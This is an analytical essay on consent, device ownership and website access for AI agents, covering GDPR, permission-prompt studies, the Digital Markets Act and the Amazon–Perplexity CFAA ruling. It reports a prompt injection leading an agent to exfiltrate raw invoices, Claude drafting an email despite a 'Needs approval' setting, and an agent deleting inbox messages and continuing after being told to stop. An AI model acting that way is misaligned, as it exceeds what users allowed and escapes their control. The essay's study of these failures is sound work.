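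They want a cryptographic record of Alice's consent to the specific park, price and date, which the booking service would check before completing the booking. OAuth has no standard for this. Signed DPoP proofs show only that the program with the right key sent the request, not that she consented to the booking. They also cover only the request's type and address, so the same proof would fit a booking for €28 or €280.

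Such a record would be a clear improvement for payments Lena approves herself, though it could cover only what she was shown. Her glasses showed only a name and an amount, and people don't always read what they approve.

When an agent acts under a standing grant, there is no separate approval to record. Lena gives the agent €300 for travel so that it won't ask her about each ticket. Chen and colleagues want services to be able to check a purchase against the limits the user set beforehand, but OAuth has no common way to do this either. With that check, the booking site could prove that the €280 room was within Lena's grant, but not that she would have chosen it, because she never told anyone whether she would.

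## Who has to agree: the user, the device's owner and the people in the record

Lena can decide what the agent does with her accounts and history, but she can't decide for her employer what runs on its laptop. It is also doubtful how far she can decide for her friends what happens to their messages.

### What makes consent valid

Under the GDPR, consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what a person wants, made by a statement or a clear action. A pre-ticked box doesn't count. Consent is free only if Lena can refuse without being penalized, so a provider that booked hotels only for users who also let it train models on their mail would probably fail this test. Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and informed if she knows who wants the data, which data they want and why. She must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it, and the company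 must be able to prove she gave it.

When Lena taps "allow", she usually isn't giving consent in this sense. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a provider can often rely on another, which is that it needs the data to perform its contract with her. For example, an agent can't find free dates without reading her calendar. When she approves a €280 hotel payment, she is authorizing a purchase, which falls mainly under contract and payment law.

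The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a listed exception applies, and performing a contract is not one of them. So the provider will normally need Lena's explicit consent to use the note about her medicine.

### The same yes on another device

Suppose Lena agreed on her phone that the agent may use the note to choose suitable rooms. The law ties consent to purposes, so the same company doesn't have to ask again if it uses the same note for the same purpose on her laptop.

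The answer changes if the new device involves another party, as Lena's work laptop does if her employer's software records the question about the refrigerator. She read nothing about that on Sunday, so her consent doesn't cover it. A careful provider would ask whether a newly connected device is hers alone, and keep sensitive subjects off it until she confirms that it is.

A separate European law, the ePrivacy Directive, does tie consent to the device. A company needs consent before it stores information on someone's equipment or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. That exception probably covers keeping Lena signed in to a browser window, but probably not an app that collects a list of the laptop's files in case it becomes useful. The consent she gave on her phone was for different equipment.

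Lena can learn little from smart glasses before she answers. The GDPR accepts oral statements, so a spoken yes can be valid, but her glasses showed only a name and an amount. That may be enough for a familiar kind of payment whose terms she has already read on her phone. For a new purpose, or for health data, the agent should wait until she has a full screen. The company might also struggle to prove who agreed if its only record is the word "yes" recorded on a crowded street.

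### Standing grants and repeated questions

Lena allowed the agent to spend up to €300 on travel, but that doesn't show that she wanted any particular booking. Arguably, the agent should therefore ask her again before doing anything important, especially if her plans have changed since she set the limit.

Under the GDPR, one consent can cover everything a company does with the data for the same purpose. A provider that relies on consent to search Lena's mail for travel confirmations therefore needs to ask her once, not before each search. It would have to ask again before using the mail for advertising. This purpose test applies to the use of data and doesn't determine whether she would have wanted a particular booking.

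The main reply to the argument is that if the agent asks about everything, Lena will learn to say yes without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, when "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving." European data protection authorities similarly warned about "click fatigue" in their 2020 guidelines on consent. If they are right, one permission that Lena has thought through may reflect more real agreement than a hundred separate approvals.

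### Approval fatigue in numbers

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so this figure alone shows little about how carefully users review them. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

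An automated reviewer, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the testers risked little because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click.

People do better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to find them.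 Lena might see a dangerous request once in several months, so Anthropic's experiment is closer to her situation in this respect.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry on tasks much like Lena's. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel with 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

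Participants in one group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
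|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Part of the difference arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for private data was not asked about it. But this can't explain all of it, because the approval rate would still have been 54% if everyone who wasn't asked had refused.

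The comparison with the model-reviewed group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple tests, and the last recruits all went into the rules group instead of being assigned at random. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that more settings mean more control. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that blocked the least.

A permission prompt that shows only the current step can hide a violation of the user's instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that can look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted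 and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
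| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. That prompt also took twice as long to read as the short description and wouldn't fit on Lena's glasses.

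These studies support asking users less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Lena's agent could ask her once about the whole trip, including the total price and cancellation terms, and leave the individual searches and forms to an automated check. Such a check does not count as consent, and it is an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic's own reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

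### What the settings promise and what the agent does

A choice on a permission screen is worth little if the program ignores it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Users can state their wishes in these ways:

- in plain language, in six proposals
- by choosing from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never", in five
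- by labelling data as private or public, in three
- by combining conditions into structured rules, in two
- by writing a program, in one.

Five other proposals have no user setting and predict what the user would allow. (One system offers both plain language and fixed options, so it counts twice.)

Michael and Roesner think a good system would take little effort, express rules precisely and enforce them without relying on a language model's judgment. None of the 21 systems does all of this. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, so most are a poor basis for a product that has to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

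The researchers tried five commercial agents in late May and early June: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. Four let users choose permissions from fixed options and often asked for approval. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked in a remote browser and had no permissions to set. It opened Gmail without asking, whereas ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission.

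The clearest mismatch between a displayed setting and the app's behaviour was in Claude. It created an email draft without asking for approval, even though the setting for creating drafts was "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request was marked as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would have expected to be asked first. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder permanently, because an old session regained its permissions when the user reopened it.

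On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. In doing so, it at least told users that a model decides which actions to stop.

Even a sincere "never" can fail, because a program has to work out which tools the rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by consequence, based on their descriptions. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan also mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. No permission gate enforced that instruction, and the agent deleted messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

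### The employer's laptop

An employer can ban private agents in a written policy, and an employee who ignores the ban may face disciplinary action. An administrator can enforce the ban with device management software, which can prevent people from installing apps and browser extensions, block an agent's website, restrict copying between work and private programs, and erase the device remotely. These measures don't stop an employee from using a cloud-run agent on a personal phone during lunch.

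The employer has good reasons to be strict. An agent that can operate the laptop can open whatever Lena can open there, including customer records and colleagues' mail, and may send parts of them to its provider while it works. Lena can't authorize this disclosure, since the data aren't hers. The employer may have to explain it to its customers even if it didn't know about the agent.

Lena's employer can also end up with her private information. If she downloads her agent's history to the laptop, the company's backup system may copy it, and the copy can remain after she leaves the job. Owning the laptop doesn't give the employer an unlimited right to read what is on it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored a man's work messaging account and transcribed his messages to his brother and fiancée. Company rules banned private use, but the European Court of Human Rights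 held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring in advance.

An employer that finds Lena's medical note in a screen recording therefore holds health data that it never needed and would find hard to justify keeping. American employers generally have more freedom to inspect their own computers, especially if they have announced that they do so. In either place, Lena is safer keeping sensitive conversations on her phone than relying on the rules that apply once they have been recorded.

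### A family tablet and a rented car

An agent on a shared tablet may not be able to identify the person using it. If Lena signs in and leaves the tablet on the sofa, her son can read her conversations and answer a request for approval, but his approval doesn't count as her consent. Separate user profiles help if the tablet has them. Otherwise, the agent should require a fingerprint, face scan or code before it displays her history or accepts an approval.

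In the unverified copy of Muse's instructions that Liu and colleagues read, the user's authority over their own household, devices and children's care is unconditional. This spares parents from having to justify every request about a child to the agent. It is less suitable when two parents disagree, or when the tablet belongs to a teenager or a flatmate, because the user is then not the only person with a say. Muse may have other safeguards.

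The car Lena rents belongs to a rental company, and someone else will drive it next week. Many cars copy a phone's contacts and recent calls when the driver connects it, and the copy may remain after the rental. Signing in to an agent through the car's own computer is riskier, because she might return the car with a session still open that can act on her accounts. If the car only displays an app running on her phone, the session stays on the phone. The rental company can decide which apps its cars accept, but its agreement doesn't make it appropriate for the next driver to read her messages.

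### The maker of the operating system

Apple and Google decide what programs can do on Lena's phone, even though they don't own it. As Liu and colleagues point out, iOS doesn't let one app operate another. An agent on an iPhone therefore can't open her airline's app and press its buttons, even if Lena and the airline both want it to. The rule has a sound security reason, since malicious software with that ability could empty a bank account. It also protects the phone maker's own assistant from competition if that assistant has access that others lack.

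Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the operating system functions that their own services use. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how this applies to Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. The Commission opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July.

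The decision covers 11 functions that determine how a user can summon an assistant, what it can learn from the screen and sensors, what it can do in other apps, and which of the phone's resources it can use. One is screen automation, in which the assistant operates an app in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Android currently reserves this for Google's own services, such as its assistant Gemini. Under the decision, Lena could give a competing agent the same ability.

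Google must make most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Google may require other companies' assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five of the functions, including screen automation. It has to publish the final terms and start accepting applications for certification by 1 May 2027.

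Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because Google, or a certifier it approves, will judge Google's competitors. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are vague enough to leave a lot of discretion. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. The article contrasts this with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, under which a gatekeeper's discretion must not determine who benefits from access.

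The criticism is fair, but some check seems necessary because a program that can read every screen and act in every app is more dangerous than headphones that connect to a phone. An independent certifier that Google doesn't choose would be the better remedy, although someone would have to pay for it.

According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google has appealed this decision and another on sharing search data to the EU's General Court, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) adds that Google considers Android already open to other services. Such a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court orders a suspension, so Google still has to prepare for the deadlines.

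Apple kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off European iPhones and iPads. It blamed EU regulators, saying they had rejected every proposal for releasing the assistant under the Digital Markets Act (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Regulators blamed Apple (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter with Apple's Tim Cook on 30 June, but the assistant was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

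### Friends, children and colleagues

In a European Commission example of what assistants could do with access to Android, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the assistant displays the flight number from the user's mail. The user has to consent to this, but nobody asks the partner for permission to read the message.

Lena doesn't need her friends' consent for her own part in such processing. The GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", which includes private correspondence and keeping an address book. She can have an agent search messages from her friends for holiday dates, as she could do herself.

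The EU's Court of Justice interprets this household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden published details about her colleagues on a website, including one woman's foot injury. The exemption did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), the exemption did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed the street. Lena could therefore lose the exemption if her agent publishes a friend's travel plans, if she uses the agent to run a business, or perhaps if her glasses continuously record people in public.

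The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the law applies to companies that provide the means for private activities. Meta therefore needs its own legal ground for using data about Lena's friends. It can hardly get consent from everyone who writes to her, so its most plausible ground is legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's or Lena's interests against those of her friends.

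Much depends on what the friends could reasonably expect. People who email Lena know that a mail company will store their messages and check them for spam. They are less likely to expect an agent to compile a file about each of them. Liu and colleagues report that, in the copy of Muse's instructions, background jobs that the agent can't schedule keep its map of the user's relationships up to date. If this is accurate, Meta can't easily claim that the map is just something Lena asked for. The copy also instructs Muse not to identify people from their faces or infer sensitive attributes, which would count in Meta's favour.

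Health data are harder to handle here too. Suppose Lena's friend Tom writes that he can't join her because he is having an operation. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions for health data, so on a strict reading the provider would need Tom's explicit consent, as would any webmail company that stored his message. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on using sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the limits of their role, when someone asks them to remove a result. An agent's provider could argue for the same treatment. That argument seems reasonable for a stored message but weaker for a line about Tom's health that the model has written into a file about him.

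The GDPR normally requires companies to inform people whose data they got from someone else. Companies are exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect those people's interests, for example by publishing the information. A message from Meta to everyone in Lena's inbox would be unwelcome, but few of her friends would know to look for a published notice.

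Children have even less say. The GDPR's rule on parental consent applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child under 16 (countries can lower the age to as little as 13). It doesn't apply when Lena tells her own agent about her son's asthma, which she decides to do as his parent. If she also mentions the allergies of a classmate who is coming to a birthday party, neither the classmate nor the classmate's parents have had any part in that decision.

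Messages from colleagues are often in a mailbox that belongs to the employer. If Lena connects that mailbox to her private agent, she gives an outside company access to data she holds only for work. The household exemption is unlikely to cover this, even if she only wanted to find a free week for her holiday.

### Who is responsible for the record

Tom's rights depend on who the controller is, because he has to send the controller any request to see or delete his data. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties. The same company can be a processor for one activity and a controller for another. For example, a provider that uses conversations to train its own models is a controller for that use, regardless of how it is described in its contract.

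| Arrangement | Probable controller | Whom Tom can ask under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-run agent on Lena's personal subscription | The provider | The provider |
| Cloud-run agent in her employer's workspace | The employer, usually with the provider as processor | The employer |
| Device-run agent that calls a model elsewhere | The model company, at least for any use it decides on itself | The model company |
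| Device-run agent with a model on the same device | Nobody, as long as Lena's use is purely personal | Nobody |

The developers of an agent that runs on a device don't become controllers merely by writing the program, because they never receive the data. The company behind the model receives whatever the agent sends it. If the devices share a relay, the relay's operator may also have duties for the conversations stored there.

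Tom therefore has the fewest rights when everything stays on Lena's phone, which is also the arrangement that exposes his message to the fewest people. No company can then build a profile of him or train a model on what he wrote, but he has no one to send a formal request to. The GDPR doesn't oblige Lena to delete the line about his operation if he asks her to.

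## Who is accessing the website: the user or the agent's maker

Lena's agent can have her permission, a valid credential and a device whose owner doesn't object, and still reach a website whose operator doesn't want it there. Suppose she has an account with a hotel site. The site's operator tells Meta to keep Muse away, but Lena sends Muse there anyway. She is entitled to use her account, but the computers behind it belong to the operator. Whether her permission is enough depends partly on whether the law treats Lena or the company that runs her agent as the user of those computers. A US federal appeals court took up this question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

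### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. Congress had break-ins in mind, such as the teenagers who got into a New York cancer centre's computer and could have changed patients' radiation doses. The Act creates criminal offences and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must prove in a case like Amazon's:

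- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorization or went beyond it.
- The defendant obtained information that way.
- The computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce and therefore practically every web server.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Loading a page obtains information, and a large company can easily spend $5,000 responding to an intruder. Disputes about agents therefore focus on who accessed the computer and whose authorization counts.

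The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, added that a public web page has no gate. An agent that only reads a hotel's published prices is therefore unlikely to violate the Act. An agent that signs in to Lena's account does pass through a gate, and the site's operator may argue that it was open only to her.

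### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The Ninth Circuit had already heard a case about a company that used people's accounts with their consent. Power Ventures ran a website that showed updates from several social networks on one page. Its users shared their Facebook logins with it and agreed to let it send promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook told the company by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but the company continued by switching to other addresses.

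In 2016 the court held that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their logins, and that the company violates the CFAA if it continues to access the platform after receiving a letter revoking its access (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The judges compared the company to someone who has a friend's key and permission to open the friend's safe deposit box. If he turns up at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, the key does not entitle him to come back in.

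On this reasoning, Lena's permission would stop protecting Meta as soon as the hotel site sent Meta a letter. But the judges in *Power Ventures* spent most of their opinion on authorization. They assumed, with little discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity's defence ten years later depended on the judges having only assumed this.

### How Amazon and Perplexity got to court

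Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store around late 2024. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released its browser, Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Comet works like Google Chrome and has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things at the user's request.

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about the "user-agent string", the line of text a browser sends to each site it visits to identify itself. Amazon wanted the string to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity declined. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity held that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, if Lena may shop at Amazon, so may her software, and Amazon has no claim to know she is using it.

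Amazon followed with a formal warning on 31 October 2025. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote for Amazon that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and must stop deploying Comet's agents in the store. A similar letter had been decisive in *Power Ventures*. Amazon sued within days under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The judge reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

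At the June hearing, Eric Tung, one of the three appeal judges, suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as quoted by Stockopedia. On 4 August the panel ruled for Perplexity and threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

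### The reasoning of the August ruling

The panel relied on a technical description from a friend-of-the-court brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, submitted with Mozilla and three other organizations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) divides Comet into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, the Assistant inside that browser, and Perplexity's AI systems on its own servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon, and the user's Amazon password stays on the user's device.

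The argument can be set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. To access a computer means to enter it, or a part of it such as a folder or database. The panel took this from *Van Buren*.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool.
3. The browser on the user's own machine sends the requests to Amazon and receives the pages.
4. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots from that machine and send back instructions on how to navigate.
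5. Therefore the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the one accessing the website, but leaves both the user and Perplexity as candidates. Perplexity remains a candidate because "whoever" includes companies in the definition that the panel cited, quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The route of the traffic decides between the two. Perplexity is like someone who directs a friend around a shop by telephone. Only the friend is in the shop, even if the caller chooses every aisle.

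Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel chose neither analogy.

Earlier cases didn't match these facts exactly either. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers, because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more, because it causes the browser to request new pages. But Perplexity's servers, unlike those of Power Ventures, did not contact the platform themselves.

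The panel treated the Californian claim in the same way, but its reasoning here is weaker. California's law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer, and it defines access to include giving a computer instructions or input. A company whose servers determine which button the browser presses next might well be causing access. The panel accepted that the state's definition may be wider, but held that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

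#### Lenity

The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule mattered in this civil case because the same words in the CFAA define both the crime and the grounds for a lawsuit. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, the customers who asked it to shop would be helping it do so, and the panel doubted that Congress meant to make them criminals.

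The panel decided that users are the ones who access Amazon, which protected them from liability as Perplexity's helpers. But that reading is safe for users only if their own access counts as authorized.

#### What the panel left open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It limited its holding to the meaning of access in the CFAA, as applied to this Assistant on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Cooley, a company might be found to have accessed a website if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly.

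The ruling was also only a prediction. To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that without one it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that fairness and the public interest supported the injunction. The panel thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued partly that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the panel answered that customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026). With more evidence, the district court could still reach a different result.

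### If the agent runs on the provider's computer

Unlike Comet, Muse and dots use a browser on a computer at Meta or OpenAI, so the hotel site receives requests from Lena's provider and none from her phone. Perplexity also sells an agent of this kind, Computer, which keeps its work in the cloud and can run for hours or even months (Fortune, 2026). The August ruling does not cover these products, so any answer about them is legal analysis rather than law.

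If the agent runs in the cloud, the premises about the user's browser and Perplexity's servers are both false. The definition of access is unchanged and the agent is still a tool, but those two premises alone don't show that Lena accesses the site.

If Lena rented a computer in a data centre and used it to read her mail, nobody would think that the rental company had read it. The location of a machine seems a poor reason to change who is responsible for what someone does with it. Courts have sometimes agreed. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, which concerned a video recorder that customers operated remotely. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the cable company owned the equipment. That was a copyright case, and the CFAA has different wording and purposes, but the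 problem was much the same.

The comparison works best if Lena chooses a room and tells the agent to book it. It is less convincing if she gave Muse a standing assignment three weeks ago and it signs in to the hotel site at 3 a.m. because a price has changed, without any action from her that night. Meta's model initiated the visit, a browser at Meta carried it out, and a store at Meta supplied the credential. Judge Tung's picture of a user handing over a key fits this arrangement well, though it did not quite fit Comet. *Power Ventures*, in which a company used its customers' logins from its own servers, also fits well.

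The following table compares the arrangements. The last two rows are predictions.

| Arrangement | What contacts the site | Where the login is | Who accesses the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's servers | With the company | The company, as the court assumed |
| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | On the user's device | Not the company |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | On the user's device | The user, on the evidence so far |
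| Device-run agent such as nanoMuse | The user's device | On the user's device | Probably the user |
| Cloud-run agent such as Muse or a dot | The provider's computer | With the provider | Unsettled, but closer to *Power Ventures* |

A finding that Meta accesses the site would not automatically make the company liable. *hiQ* would still protect its access to public pages. Meta would risk liability if it accessed pages behind a login after the site had told it to stay out. A booking agent needs those pages, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the August ruling for access to them.

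### A task that changes computers halfway

Suppose Lena starts the hotel booking with an agent that works in the browser on her laptop. It signs in, compares rooms and fills in her dates. Then she closes the laptop, and the product passes the job to one of the provider's computers, which completes the payment.

If the route of the traffic determines who accessed the site, Lena did until she closed the laptop, and the provider did afterwards. This would be a fairly literal reading of the CFAA, which concerns each access rather than the task it belongs to. One argument for it is that the signed-in session had to move to the provider for the work to continue, which gave the provider a credential it had not held before. But Lena's instruction, the account and the model choosing the clicks all stayed the same, so it would be strange if the provider committed a federal offence because she closed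 her laptop.

A court could instead ask who controls the task from beginning to end. If control means choosing each click, the provider controls both halves of Lena's booking, but Perplexity had the same control, which makes the August ruling hard to explain. If control means giving the instruction, Lena controls both halves, but Power Ventures lost even though its customers had also agreed to what it did. No single test gives the same answer for both halves and agrees with both Ninth Circuit decisions.

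A dot can also switch the other way and work directly on its owner's laptop. The site then gets its requests from the laptop, as Amazon does with Comet. The ruling could therefore protect the same agent for only part of a day.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises AI companies that a product is less likely to raise problems under the CFAA if the user's device remains the point of contact with other sites. Following this advice would also keep logins off the provider's computers, which is good for Lena's privacy. But it gives companies a legal reason to run agents on whatever machine the user has open, including an employer's laptop.

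### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported the request on 18 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned Amazon down on 10 September and left the panel's August ruling in place. The timing suggests that this order simply denied the rehearing. A denial keeps the panel's interpretation in force for lower courts in the circuit, but it isn't a second judgment on the merits. The lawsuit went back to the district court.

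Ten days later, on the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the agent, and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had accepted as customers.

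According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had never announced that Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta did not comment on the block. It had promised at the launch that the agent itself cannot see passwords, but Amazon objects to another company holding its customers' logins at all.

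On Monday 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin, Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel based its August ruling on the premise that those servers don't contact Amazon directly. If Amazon is alleging that they do, a court would have to establish whether that is true. Constantin describes both the new complaint and the blocking of Muse as relying on contract law, not anti-hacking law.

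By 24 September Amazon was also planning to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If it did, changing providers wouldn't help Lena.

### Choice and control

EFF and its allies fear that companies will use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, to get rid of competitors. They point out in their brief that airlines and other businesses have gone to court for decades, relying partly on the CFAA, to stop tools that compare prices. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked. EFF argues that if a site owner's objection were enough to make access a crime, owners could also forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. The panel accepted part of this argument when it wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer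 choice" and hold back a new technology.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were more concerned about reporters and researchers, who increasingly study online platforms with automated tools. Many of these tools depend on volunteers who share access to their own accounts. In their joint brief, the two groups argued that liability would discourage such work (ACLU, 2026). EFF gives the example of ProPublica journalists who used a program that posed as an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers.

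These arguments are strongest when an agent is reading public pages. EFF's brief points out that most of Amazon's pages are open to anyone, but that does little to justify access by an agent that signs in and spends money.

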